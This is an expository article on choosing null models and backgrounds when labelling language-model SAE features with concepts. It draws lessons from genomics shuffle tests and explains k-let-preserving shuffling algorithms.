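# Choosing null distributions when attributing concepts to language model features

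## What does it mean for a feature to track a concept, and compared with what?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work consists of labeling the network's parts. For example, a researcher might notice that one internal unit of a language model is active mostly on contracts and statutes, and label it "legal text". In doing so, the researcher makes a concept claim, which is a claim that the unit responds to the named concept and not just to something that accompanies it, such as a word common in legal writing.

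Every claim that a feature tracks a concept contains a comparison, even if it is unstated. For example, saying that a unit tracks legal text means that it is more active on legal text than on some background, which the researcher chooses. The same data can look like overwhelming evidence with one background and almost no evidence with another. Geneticists met this problem decades ago when they searched DNA for patterns too frequent to be due to chance, and much of what they learned applies to text.

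### Tokens, heads and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers, usually a few thousand, called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives. Researchers call these running sums the residual stream.

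Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Claims about a head are therefore often about which tokens it weights heavily, for instance that it gives high weight to the subject of the sentence.

Single activations are hard to read, because one number in the vector tends to play a part in many unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a small separate network with two halves, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set out in two equations. In slightly simplified notation:

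a = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Va + c

The encoder (top line) turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector a, and the function σ sets most entries of a to zero. The decoder (bottom line) rebuilds x as x̂, a weighted sum of the columns of V. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the vector a sparse. Each entry of a is one SAE feature, and the matching column of V is that feature's direction. A feature "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero.

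The dictionaries are large and the features rarely fire. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. These SAEs have about 65,000 features per layer, and only the 50 or 100 strongest stay active on any token. With 100 active, features fire on about 0.15% of tokens on average.

A feature does not necessarily mean anything. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish a feature, which is a number the network computes, from a concept, which is a quality that a text may or may not have and that a person can describe in words. They call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This standard is demanding because it covers texts where the feature is inactive as well as those where it is active.

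### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read through 65,000 features per layer by hand, so *Qwen-Scope* describes two other ways to match features with concepts. A researcher who starts from a concept can collect texts that show it and texts that do not, then look for the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets. A researcher who starts from a feature can collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common.

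*SAE-Audit* (2026) follows a typical version of the second route. A language model reads the six passages that activate a feature most strongly and six that don't activate it, then suggests two candidate names. Another language model, given only the chosen name, tries to sort ten active passages from ten inactive ones. In one comparison, 46% of the SAE features' names passed when the active passages came from the very top of the feature's range. Only 25% passed when the test also included passages that activate the feature weakly, so a name that fits the strongest examples may fit the rest of the feature's activity badly.

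The inactive passages are the background here. If they are drawn from the whole corpus, they will include texts such as recipes and football reports, which are not legal documents and seldom contain the word "shall". The names "legal text" and "the word *shall*" will then sort the passages about equally well, so we can't use the score to determine which name is right.

### Enrichment, and an example that reverses

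A common way to put a number on the comparison is enrichment:

enrichment = P(concept | feature fires) / P(concept | background)

Enrichment is the share of the feature's firings at which the concept is present, divided by the share of the background at which it is present. A value of 1 means no association. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses enrichment against contrasting corpora as one of three grounds for shortlisting features that belong to a subject area. Other studies use the same measure under other names.

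In an invented example, a feature fires on 200 tokens of a corpus, and 60 of them (30%) are in legal documents. Legal documents contain 3% of the corpus's tokens, so the enrichment is 0.30 / 0.03 = 10, and "legal text" looks like a good label.

The researcher then looks at the tokens and finds words like "shall" and "pursuant", so they gather other positions in the corpus with these words, in the same proportions as among the 200. Of these positions, 28% are in legal documents, so enrichment against this background is 0.30 / 0.28, or about 1.07. The feature fires on these words hardly more readily in legal documents than elsewhere.

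The feature's activity is the same in both calculations, but the conclusion has reversed. Positions with these words are 0.28 / 0.03, or about 9.3, times as likely to lie in a legal document as an average position, and multiplying 9.3 by 1.07 gives the tenfold enrichment. The factor of 9.3 comes from the vocabulary of the corpus, and anyone could measure it with a text search, without using the model. Only the remaining factor of 1.07 can be attributed to the feature.

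Whether this undermines the label depends on the claim. The tenfold figure is accurate and perhaps useful for someone who wants a rough filter for legal documents, but the relevant figure is 1.07 if the claim is that the model has a representation of legal language as such. Neither ratio measures coverage. If the corpus holds a million tokens, 30,000 of them are legal and the feature fires on 60 of those, or 0.2%. By the standard of Peng and colleagues, this falls far short of marking the concept's presence and absence.

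Real cases resemble the invented one. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for features that respond to 26 fact patterns from trade-secret law, such as the plaintiff having taken no security measures. They had a language model write short passages with and without each pattern, and scored features by AUC, the probability that a passage with the pattern ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. In the middle layers of three models, the best single feature for each pattern averaged between 0.94 and 0.96, while random sets of five features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words was almost perfect on the same passages. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their classifiers on the full activations do not separate the legal pattern from the wording that expresses it. The same limitation applies to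 the single features, which they tested on the same texts.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether tokens alone can activate features that supposedly track reasoning. It inserted the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contains no reasoning. This produced a statistically significant increase in activation for 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

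Enrichment is also a weak measure for rare concepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how researchers accept or reject such findings, uses single tokens as concepts and accepts a feature when its enrichment exceeds four. Suppose a token occurs m times among N tokens, and a feature fires F times, including on all m occurrences. Enrichment is then (m/F) / (m/N) = N/F, which does not depend on m, so a token that occurs three times gets the same score as one that occurs a hundred times. In an early run, the top tokens of the twelve "most selective" features had only 3 to 29 occurrences, so the study began requiring at least 60.

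### The vocabulary of testing

The test statistic is the number that measures the association, here the enrichment ratio. The null model is the procedure that generates data as they would be if the claimed association were absent. Running the null model many times and computing the test statistic each time gives the null distribution. *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve, 2015) uses the terms in this way and defines the p-value as the share of the null distribution that is at least as large as the observed value.

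In practice researchers often add one to the top and bottom of the fraction, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

B is the number of runs. The correction keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold however few runs there are, and it stops p from reaching zero. With 20 runs, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

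For the invented feature, a simple null model draws 200 positions at random from the background and counts how many lie in legal documents. If the background is the whole corpus, the draws contain 6 legal tokens on average, give or take 2 or 3, and no realistic number of runs will produce 60. If the background is positions with the same words, the average is 56, and 60 or more turn up in roughly three runs out of ten. (Both figures treat the 200 tokens as independent of one another, which tokens from one document are not.)

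A p-value measures how surprising a result would be under the null model, while the effect size measures how big the association is. With enough text, almost any feature can be statistically significant, even if its association with the concept is weak. If the invented data were multiplied by a hundred, the feature would fire on 20,000 tokens, of which 6,000 would be legal, compared with 5,600 expected from the matched background. The p-value would fall below one in a billion, but enrichment would still be 1.07.

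Effect sizes depend on the background as much as p-values do. *The Dead Salmons* describes classifiers that predicted the mood of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none of them significantly beat classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

Null models differ in which properties of the real data they preserve. Ferkingstad and colleagues point out that a null model that preserves everything returns the original data, which leaves nothing to test. They add that one that preserves too little produces data that could never have occurred, and nearly anything looks significant by comparison. Their example is a long series of coin tosses in which someone suspects too many heads among the first 100. One null model shuffles all the tosses freely, and the other shuffles them in pairs to preserve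 any link between neighbouring tosses.

Suppose, in the extreme case, that the second toss of each pair always copies the first. The first 100 tosses then contain only 50 independent ones, so a large excess of heads is more likely to occur by chance. If the coin is fair, the probability of 60 or more heads in those 100 tosses is about 0.03 under free shuffling and about 0.10 under shuffling in pairs. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is significant only under free shuffling.

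The p-value tends to be larger when the null model preserves more of the data's structure, a pattern Ferkingstad and colleagues call the null complexity principle. There are exceptions. If heads usually followed tails in a series of coin flips, preserving the pairs of flips would make p smaller. In text, however, neighbouring tokens tend to be alike because they share a document and a subject, so a null model that scatters tokens independently will usually make features look better than they are.

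### Four things to randomise

A null model has to randomise something. For a concept claim there are four candidates, and each answers a different question.

- Randomising the input text, while keeping chosen properties such as its word counts, answers whether the feature responds to anything beyond the properties kept.
- Randomising the concept labels, so that "legal" and "not legal" land on arbitrary texts, answers whether an association this strong could arise by chance.
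- Randomising the feature directions answers whether this feature is special or an arbitrary direction in the same activation space would do as well.
- Randomising the network weights, and then repeating the whole analysis, answers whether the association comes from what the network learned in training or was already there in the architecture and the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which null they used for this reason. They also need to report what the randomisation preserves, because two ways of shuffling the same labels can give opposite results. Shuffling the legal labels freely over the invented corpus leaves about 3% of the feature's firings in "legal" text, so the feature passes with an enrichment near 10. Shuffling them only among positions that carry the same word preserves how often each word is labelled legal. This leaves 28%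 of the firings in "legal" text, and the feature fails.

### Associated with a concept, or used for it

Saying that a feature tracks a concept often combines two claims: that the feature is associated with the concept, and that the model uses the feature for it. A feature is associated with a concept when it is more active where the concept is present than in the background. The model uses the feature for the concept when the feature's activity changes what the model then does with that concept. Every comparison described so far tests only association. To test use, a researcher has to remove or amplify the feature's contribution and observe the output.

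A feature can detect a concept well without making the model write about it. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that fires on the word "primary" and whose direction also points to that word in the model's vocabulary. It is an excellent detector, but when they amplified it moderately, the model did not start to write about primary things. When they amplified it strongly, the output broke down into repetitions of "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Across the features they sampled, those in early layers mostly reflected the input, those in late layers mostly affected the output, and few did both.

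In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what activates a feature with what it promotes for 215 features of the same model family, and found that the two descriptions did not match in 70.7% of cases. This figure overstates the disagreement, because most of the mismatches link related ideas. For example, one is a feature labelled "Legislative codes and statutes", which fires on legal citations and promotes words like "enacted" and "amended". Only 7% of cases had no established connection, such as a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

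Association is still evidence of use. When *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* removed strongly enriched features one at a time, the model's prediction error rose significantly more on the associated token than elsewhere for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar firing rates and strengths. Removal may have been too weak a test for some of the other 55%, because amplifying features where they are normally inactive supported some that removal had missed. Neither intervention showed use for 30% of the features, despite their strong associations.

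## What went wrong in genomics when the background was too simple?

In 1999 two pairs of researchers tested nearly the same set of messenger RNAs (mRNAs) and reached opposite conclusions because they shuffled the sequences differently. mRNAs are the copies of genes from which a cell builds proteins. Each is a single strand of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U. A pairs with U and G pairs with C, so the strand can fold back and bind to itself, forming paired stretches called stems and unpaired loops. Programs can predict the most stable fold of a sequence and estimate its folding energy in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). A more negative energy means a more stable fold.

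The researchers wanted to know whether mRNAs fold more stably than one would expect by chance. If they do, evolution may have favoured structure in the message itself, on top of the protein it encodes. Since the late 1980s, the usual null model had been to shuffle the bases of each sequence, fold the shuffled copies, and compute a Z-score:

Z = (energy of the real sequence − mean energy of its shuffled copies) / standard deviation of the copies' energies

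A negative Z means that the real sequence folds more stably than its shuffled copies.

### One set of messages, two shuffles

Seffens and Digby applied this method to 51 mRNAs, mostly from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). *Calculation of folding energies of single-stranded nucleic acid sequences* (Forsdyke, 2007), a critical history of the dispute, reports that 40 of the 51 had negative Z-scores and that the average was −1.23. Shuffling single bases preserves the number of As, Cs, Gs and Us in an mRNA but not their order.

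Workman and Krogh re-examined 46 of these mRNAs. With single-base shuffling, they got the same result as Seffens and Digby: 38 of the 46 had negative Z-scores, with an average of −1.59. But when they used a shuffle that also preserved how often each dinucleotide occurs, the real mRNAs folded no more stably than the shuffled ones.

The explanation is how the programs compute folding energy. They add a positive term for each loop and a negative term for each stack of two neighbouring base pairs in a stem. The size of the negative term depends on both pairs. In *Structural RNA has lower folding energy than random RNA*, Clote, Ferré and colleagues give the example that, stacked against its complement, A followed by C contributes −2.24 kcal/mol, A followed by G contributes −2.08, and C followed by C contributes −3.26. The stacks for AC and AG contain the same two base pairs, one A–U and one G–C,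 so counts of single bases can't account for the difference between them.

A message rich in strongly stacking dinucleotides will therefore tend to fold stably in almost any order that keeps them. Single-base shuffling breaks them up, so the shuffled copies fold less stably even if the original has no special structure. Seffens and Digby's own data gave some evidence of this. When they shuffled whole codons, the three-base units that each specify an amino acid, at least two thirds of the dinucleotides stayed intact and the average Z-score shrank from −1.23 to −0.63. Dinucleotide counts played the same role here as "shall" and "pursuant" did in the invented legal-feature example.

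Low-order statistics, such as how often each dinucleotide occurs, can predict differences in folding energy without folding any sequences. *Folding Free Energies of 5′-UTRs Impact Post-Transcriptional Regulation on a Genomic Scale*, a study of yeast, averages the stacking energies of the 16 dinucleotides, weighted by their frequency. The average was −1.95 kcal/mol for protein-coding sequences and −1.74 kcal/mol for the untranslated ends of messenger RNAs. Ranking the classes of sequence by their share of G and C bases alone gave the same order.

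### What survived the stricter shuffle

A null model that preserves more could also hide real structure, so it needs testing on sequences whose structure is already known. Some RNAs are never translated into proteins and function through their shape. One is transfer RNA (tRNA), which brings amino acids to the site where the cell assembles a protein. Workman and Krogh compared five tRNAs with 100 dinucleotide shuffles of each and found no clear difference. This was worrying because it suggested that their test might miss structure everywhere.

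Clote and colleagues repeated the comparison with 530 tRNAs and 1,000 random sequences for each. The tRNAs had Z-scores of around −1.5, and some other structural RNAs had Z-scores of around −4. The mRNAs again looked like random sequences with the same dinucleotide frequencies. The average p-value for tRNA was about 0.12, which is weak evidence for any single molecule. But sequences with no signal would average 0.5, and a shift of this size across 530 sequences is unlikely to be due to chance. Clote and colleagues suggest that the tRNA signal is weak because natural tRNA contains chemically modified bases, which they replaced with ordinary ones before computing the folds.

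Freyhult, Gardner and Moulton (2005), in *A comparison of RNA folding measures*, reached a similar result with 13 groups of non-coding RNA and 500 shuffles per sequence. Non-coding RNAs generally had lower energies than their dinucleotide-matched shuffles, but a control set of 32 protein-coding sequences did not. Using 565 tRNAs, they too disagreed with the conclusion Workman and Krogh drew from five. They also found that many RNAs with significantly low energies have several alternative folds, so a low Z-score doesn't show that a molecule has one definite shape.

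The question about mRNA remained open because only 2 of the 46 mRNAs that Workman and Krogh tested came from bacteria. Katz and Burge (2003), in *Widespread Selection for Local RNA Secondary Structure in Coding Regions*, analysed each species separately. They also built a stricter shuffle, which swaps codons for the same amino acid only in combinations that preserve the dinucleotide counts. The encoded protein and codon usage therefore stay the same too. Katz and Burge measured folding in windows of 50 bases, because longer structures would seldom have room to form while the cell is translating the mRNA.

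For 4,290 genes of the bacterium *E. coli*, the real sequences averaged −218.6 kcal/mol per thousand bases. The shuffled versions compared with them as follows:

| What the shuffle preserves | Average energy of shuffled sequences | Difference from real sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Dinucleotide counts | −208.8 | 9.8 |
| Protein and codon usage | −211.6 | 7.0 |
| Protein, codon usage and dinucleotide counts | −213.8 | 4.8 |

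The strictest shuffle removed about half of the largest difference, but the rest remained highly significant. In human genes, Katz and Burge found a difference when they preserved only protein and codon usage, but it disappeared once they also preserved dinucleotides. They report significant extra structure in 10 of 14 bacterial species, although they mark only nine in their species-by-species results. Yeast was the only one of the six eukaryotes that had it. Workman and Krogh's negative result was right for most of the organisms in their sample, but it didn't extend to bacteria.

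The surviving difference of 4.8 is only about 2% of the total folding energy, and its p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵ because there are thousands of genes. When Katz and Burge removed the most stable window from each *E. coli* gene, and every window overlapping it, the difference halved. One or two short stretches per gene could account for the whole difference.

### The case against preserving pairs

Forsdyke argues that the dinucleotide shuffle removes part of the effect it is supposed to test. Folding energy depends on adjacent pairs, so a shuffle that preserves the counts of those pairs also preserves much of what makes a sequence fold. If evolution made strongly stacking pairs more common because folding was useful, preserving their counts would build some of that adaptation into the null model.

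Workman and Krogh considered this unlikely, because non-coding DNA from the same organism has similar dinucleotide frequencies. Forsdyke replies that DNA can also fold when its two strands separate, and that the potential to do so is widespread in non-coding DNA. A pressure to fold could therefore have shaped both coding and non-coding DNA.

This is a good argument about what the dinucleotide shuffle can establish. A negative result means that the pair counts are enough to explain the folding energy, but it doesn't explain how those counts arose. The argument still doesn't justify the original inference, because anything else that changed the pair counts would also produce negative Z-scores under single-base shuffling. Forsdyke proposes testing instead whether a sequence's total folding energy is significantly below zero. That standard is too easy to meet, since even *E. coli* sequences that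 keep only their dinucleotide counts have an average folding energy of −208.8.

Forsdyke also objects that Katz and Burge shuffled whole messages before cutting them into windows, so a shuffled window can differ in composition from the real window in the same place. This probably matters more for claims about particular windows than for averages over thousands of genes, but it shows that a null model can preserve a property at one scale and not at another.

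Later work also chose which properties to preserve based on the rival explanations. In *A possible universal role for mRNA secondary structure in bacterial translation*, the randomised sequences keep the same amino acids, base composition and codon composition. A significant difference in folding energy between the real and randomised sequences then means that selection on these properties can't explain the result and some further factor is needed, though the test doesn't identify it.

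### Binding sites that come in clusters

Shuffling a sequence tests what its symbols do in combination. Other questions in genomics concern where things lie along a chromosome, which is closer to asking where in a corpus a feature fires. Ferkingstad and colleagues asked whether a protein called MitF binds to human DNA inside genes more often than expected by chance. MitF is a transcription factor, a protein that regulates genes by binding near them.

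They divided the genome into regions and kept the 73 that had at least one gene and five MitF binding sites. Their test statistic was the number of sites inside genes. The simplest null model places every site uniformly and independently within its region, so this number follows a binomial distribution with parameters n, the number of sites in the region, and p, the proportion of the region covered by genes. After correcting for the number of tests, sites fell inside genes significantly more often than this model predicts in 9 of the 73 regions.

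Binding sites tend to come in clusters a few hundred bases long, and genes usually run to several thousand, so a cluster usually lies wholly inside or wholly outside a gene. The second null model kept the observed distances between neighbouring sites and shuffled only their order. Under this model, no region was significant, and in one region the p-value rose from below 0.0005 to 0.1.

An invented example shows why the change can be so large. Suppose genes cover half of a region, and all ten sites in the region fall inside genes. If the sites were independent, the probability of this would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. If they form two tight clusters of five, only two placements are independent, and the probability is 1/4. A feature that fires 200 times in a dozen contracts raises the same problem, because the 200 firings are not independent.

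A test that never rejected anything would also produce high p-values, so the higher p-values alone don't show that the second null model is better. Ferkingstad and colleagues therefore simulated sites and segments independently of each other, so that every significant result was a false rejection. When the sites were clustered, uniform placement produced 17 false rejections in 100 tests using the exact formula and 19 using random sampling. Preserving the distances between sites produced none. Clustering the segments instead of the sites caused no false rejections under any of the null models they tried.

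They then tested the real MitF sites against simulated segments. Uniform placement gave a false rejection in 1 of the 73 regions, but in 4 of the 14 regions with at least ten sites. More data made the problem worse because it gave the test more power to detect clustering, which was enough to contradict the null model. Preserving the distances again gave no false rejections.

Tests against the distance-preserving null model could still detect strong associations. The same authors tested whether 47 transcription factors bind preferentially in DNA regions whose chemical marks suggest a role in gene regulation. For some factors, both null models gave the lowest p-value possible with 10,000 random samples. When the authors pooled the binding sites of all the factors, the association was highly significant under both null models.

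### Preservation hierarchies and the null complexity principle

A null model defines which rearrangements of the data are permitted. One null model preserves more than another if it permits only some of the other's rearrangements. A series of null models ordered this way is a preservation hierarchy. Sandve, Gundersen and colleagues (2010) built this idea into software for comparing features of a genome, described in *The Genomic HyperBrowser*. For a set of segments, the software's least strict option keeps only the total length covered. Stricter options also keep the length of each segment, then the lengths of the gaps between segments, and the strictest keeps every segment in place.

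Their example tests whether a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA overlaps a family of short repeated sequences more than expected in 19 regions of a mouse chromosome. When they moved the mark and kept only the total length it covered, the overlap was significant in 10 regions. When they kept the length of each marked segment, the number fell to 1, and when they also kept the gaps, it fell to 0. When they moved the repeats instead, the corresponding numbers were 10, 5 and 4. The result depended on which of the two they randomised as well as on how much structure they preserved. Ferkingstad and colleagues recommend randomising the one with the simpler structure and leaving the more complex one in place.

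Variance explains the null complexity principle, the tendency of p-values to rise as a null model preserves more. Let Xᵢ be 1 if there is a binding site at position i and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be 1 if position i is inside a gene and 0 otherwise. The number of sites inside genes is then

T = Σᵢ yᵢXᵢ

and its variance is

Var(T) = Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢyⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The covariance Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) is positive when a site at i makes a site at j more likely. Clustered sites have positive covariances at short distances, which increase the variance of T. A null model that scatters the sites independently omits these covariances. This usually leaves the mean of T unchanged but makes the null distribution too narrow, so an ordinary value of T can look extreme.

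In the region with ten sites, the expected number inside genes, T, is five whether or not the sites are independent. If they are independent, the variance of T is 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5. If they form two clusters of five, T is five times the number of clusters inside genes, and its variance is 25 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 12.5. The standard deviation rises from about 1.6 to about 3.5, so a count of eight or nine is no longer unusual.

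The principle fails when neighbours are negatively correlated. Suppose the ten sites repel one another and lie at nearly regular intervals, so that almost any placement that preserves the intervals puts four to six of them inside genes. Seven inside genes would then be surprising. But independent placement puts seven or more there about 17% of the time, so a test based on the simpler null model would miss an association.

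Ferkingstad and colleagues consider this case uncommon. In several large collections of genomic data, they counted each point's neighbours within a set distance and compared the count with the number expected under independent placement. Nearly all the data showed clustering. They still advise researchers to demonstrate that the principle holds for their problem rather than assume it. Where it holds, they suggest using the most restrictive null model that leaves enough freedom for a useful test.

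Preserving the arrangement of the points doesn't rule out every rival explanation, because a third property may influence both of the things being compared. Sandve and colleagues tested whether the boundaries of exons (segments of genes that remain in the finished message) in yeast are linked to places where the two strands of DNA tend to separate. When they placed the boundaries uniformly at random, the link was significant, with p-values below 0.0005. But exons contain more G and C than their surroundings, and these bases also affect where the strands separate. When the null model placed boundaries according to the local G and C content, only one yeast chromosome still showed a significant link. The link is real, but G and C content may explain it entirely.

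### Backgrounds that are "too null"

A null model can preserve longer runs of adjacent symbols and still be too simple, as Simcha, Price and Geman (2012) found in *The Limits of De Novo DNA Motif Discovery*. They studied programs that search for motifs, which are short DNA patterns that a group of genes share and that may regulate them. Many of these programs test a motif against a Markov model, which generates artificial DNA by drawing each base with probabilities that depend on the preceding few. A sixth-order model uses the preceding six, so it reproduces the average frequencies of runs of seven bases.

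One study ran MEME, a motif-finding program, about 15,000 times on randomly chosen groups of yeast genes. The DNA was real but the groups were arbitrary, so significant motifs should have appeared no more often than expected by chance. MEME measured significance against a sixth-order Markov model of yeast DNA, and it reported strong motifs too often. Its scores are E-values, the number of equally strong motifs expected by chance. E-values are always larger than the matching p-values, yet these were too small even to be valid p-values.

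Markov backgrounds were too simple partly because a single model describes an average sequence. In both yeast and human DNA, the share of A and T bases varied more between real sequences than a sixth-order model allows. Dinucleotide frequencies also differed between groups of genes, with group membership explaining 3% to 16% of the variance in the DNA near genes and up to 27% in human introns (the parts of a gene that the cell removes from the RNA copy). Real genomes also contain many repeated elements, such as Alu, which makes up about a tenth of the human genome. Simcha and colleagues call Markov backgrounds "too null" because they contain much less structure than real DNA with no regulatory role.

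The equivalent for text would be a word-sequence model fitted to an entire corpus. It could reproduce the average frequency of every seven-word phrase and still not account for differences between documents, such as a contract and a recipe.

To fix this, they compared real sequences with other real sequences. For each group of genes, they tested whether a motif was more common there than in DNA from other genes. A repeated element with no special connection to the group would then appear on both sides of the comparison. In random groups, the method's reported error rates were roughly accurate. A second version first accounted for the frequencies of single bases and dinucleotides, then tested whether the motif added anything beyond them.

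They also split each group in half, searched for motifs in one half and tested them on the other. They scored the motifs by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. On yeast sequences grouped by the transcription factors that bind them, MEME's motifs averaged 0.784 on the sequences used to find them but only 0.536 on the held-out ones. A pattern that fits a small group well may fit it by accident, because the program searches so many patterns.

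Motifs that were significant against a real background also performed better on held-out sequences. For yeast genes grouped by similar activity, significant motifs from the simpler version of the method averaged 0.722, and the others averaged 0.531. The gap was much smaller in human data, 0.569 against 0.510, so even a well-calibrated test could find effects too weak to be much use for prediction. Accounting for bases and dinucleotides raised average performance on all three real datasets, which means the low-order statistics themselves carried some of the information about group membership.

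The programs also missed motifs that were present. Simcha and colleagues planted known motifs in artificial DNA made of independently drawn bases, which avoided the difficulties of a real background. The average AUC was 0.865 when the correct motif was supplied. The best of the five programs reached only 0.718 on held-out sequences, because the groups were too small to search among so many possible patterns. Failing to find a motif in groups of this size is therefore weak evidence that the genes don't share one.

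## How is a sequence shuffled while its short-range statistics stay fixed?

The mRNA dispute centered on a shuffle that keeps every dinucleotide count. This is harder to produce than an ordinary shuffle because moving a single letter breaks the pairs on either side of it and makes new pairs where it lands.

A k-let is a run of k adjacent symbols. Overlapping runs all count, so when k = 2, ACGAC contains AC twice, CG once and GA once. The shuffle should draw uniformly at random from all sequences with the same k-let counts as the original, because producing some arrangements more often than others would distort the null distribution.

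### Permutation, Markov chains and swapping

Plain permutation puts the symbols in random order. *uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual procedure, which swaps a randomly chosen symbol with the last one, then repeats this on everything before the last position. Every order is equally likely and the count of each symbol stays the same, but the pair counts change, and the new pairs can be very unnatural. *Probing the statistical properties of unknown texts* (Amancio, Altmann and colleagues, 2013) compared 15 English books with shuffled copies. On average, the number of different words that ever appear twice in a row, as in "the the", was only 5% as large in the originals as in the shuffled copies.

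If a Markov chain draws each symbol based on the previous one, its output matches the original sequence's pair counts only on average. For example, AATAT has one AA, two ATs and one TA. One of its three As is followed by A and the other two by T, so the chain moves from A to A with probability 1/3 and from A to T with probability 2/3. It always moves from T to A. Starting from A, it generates AATAT with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 = 4/27. The only other sequence with the same pair counts, ATAAT, is equally likely, so the chain reproduces the counts with probability 8/27, or about 30%.

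Swapping starts from the original and repeatedly exchanges two stretches of it. Kandel, Matias and colleagues (1996), in *Shuffling Biological Sequences*, point out that the pair counts survive if both stretches begin with the same letter and both end with the same letter. In their example, shown here with brackets around the two stretches, both begin and end with A:

TTAC(ACTGA)TTC(AAGTTA)AT → TTAC(AAGTTA)TTC(ACTGA)AT

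To preserve longer k-lets, the swapped stretches must share their first k − 1 letters and their last k − 1 letters. Kandel and colleagues prove that swaps can reach every sequence with the same k-let counts, although a sequence that begins and ends with the same k − 1 letters may need a rotation first. They also prove that all these sequences become equally likely as the number of swaps goes to infinity, with minor changes for very short sequences.

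They could only conjecture how many swaps are enough in practice. In their simulations on random DNA, the triplet counts levelled off after fewer steps than the sequence had letters. Shuffling text would be much slower, because the method picks four positions at random and makes a swap only if two pairs match. With four equally common bases, about 1 attempt in 16 succeeds. If two random positions in a text hold the same word 1% of the time, about 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

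### The Euler method

In 1985 Altschul and Erickson published the first method that keeps pair or triplet counts exactly and makes every sequence with those counts equally likely. Kandel and colleagues generalised it to subsequences of any length k, and Jiang and colleagues implemented a faster version in their program uShuffle. The method treats shuffling as a problem about walks on a graph and has five steps.

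1. Draw one vertex for each distinct (k − 1)-let in the sequence.
2. For each occurrence of a k-let, draw an arrow from the vertex for its first k − 1 symbols to the vertex for its last k − 1 symbols.
3. For every vertex except the one where the sequence ends, choose at random the arrow by which the walk will leave that vertex for the last time. These last exits must form a tree leading to the final vertex.
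4. Put the other exits from each vertex in random order.
5. Start at the vertex where the original sequence starts and follow the exits in the chosen order, writing down the symbols, until every arrow has been used.

Reading the original sequence from left to right traces an Eulerian walk, which uses every arrow exactly once. Any other Eulerian walk with the same start and end uses the same arrows in a different order, so it gives a sequence with the same counts of k-lets and of all shorter runs.

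For AATAT with k = 2, the vertices are A and T. One arrow goes from A back to A, two go from A to T, and one goes from T to A. The walk must start at A and end at T.

The third step is needed because some orders of exits end the walk before it has used every arrow. Suppose the exits from A come in the order T, T, A. The walk goes A, T, A, T and stops because T has no exits left, leaving the arrow from A to A unused. The last exit from A must therefore lead to T. In a larger graph, when the walk leaves a vertex for the last time, it arrives either at its end or at a vertex it will leave later. Following the last exits from any vertex therefore moves forward in the walk and eventually reaches the final vertex, so the last exits form a tree.

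Every such tree is compatible with the same number of walks. Choosing a tree uniformly at random and then ordering the remaining exits at random therefore makes every walk equally likely. Altschul and Erickson found their trees by trial and error, which could be slow. Jiang and colleagues use an algorithm by David Wilson that builds the tree from random walks:

- Begin with a tree that contains only the final vertex.
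- Start at any vertex outside the tree and follow random exits until the walk reaches the tree.
- If the walk returns to a vertex it has already visited, erase the loop it has just made.
- Add the remaining path to the tree, and repeat until the tree contains every vertex.

In the AATAT graph, Wilson's algorithm starts at A and picks one of three exits. With probability 1/3 it picks the arrow back to A, erases the resulting loop and tries again. Otherwise it picks one of the two arrows to T, which becomes the last exit from A. The remaining two arrows, one to A and one to T, can come in either order. If the arrow to A comes first, the walk spells AATAT, and if it comes second, ATAAT. Of the 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 distinct arrangements of the letters, only these two keep all the pair counts.

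The same reasoning gives a formula for the number of valid sequences:

N = τ × d(t)! × ∏ (d(v) − 1)! / ∏ m(L)!

Here τ is the number of trees, t is the final vertex, and d(v) is the number of exits from vertex v. The first product runs over all vertices except t. The second runs over the distinct k-lets L, where m(L) is the number of times L occurs. We divide by the second product because exchanging two identical arrows does not change the sequence. AATAT has two trees, three exits from A, one exit from T and two copies of AT, so N = 2 × 1! × 2! / 2! = 2.

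Under this null model, the original is one of N equally likely sequences, so the exact p-value of any test is at least 1/N. For AATAT, N is 2, so no test can give a p-value below 0.5.

Computing time is seldom an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues timed uShuffle on random sequences of about 4,000 to 16 million English letters. Preserving pairs took about 1.5 times as long as plain permutation on average, and preserving triplets about twice as long. The program stores only the k-lets that occur, so a large alphabet doesn't exhaust memory. However, its C library reads strings of characters and would need adapting to handle the tens of thousands of token IDs in a language model's vocabulary.

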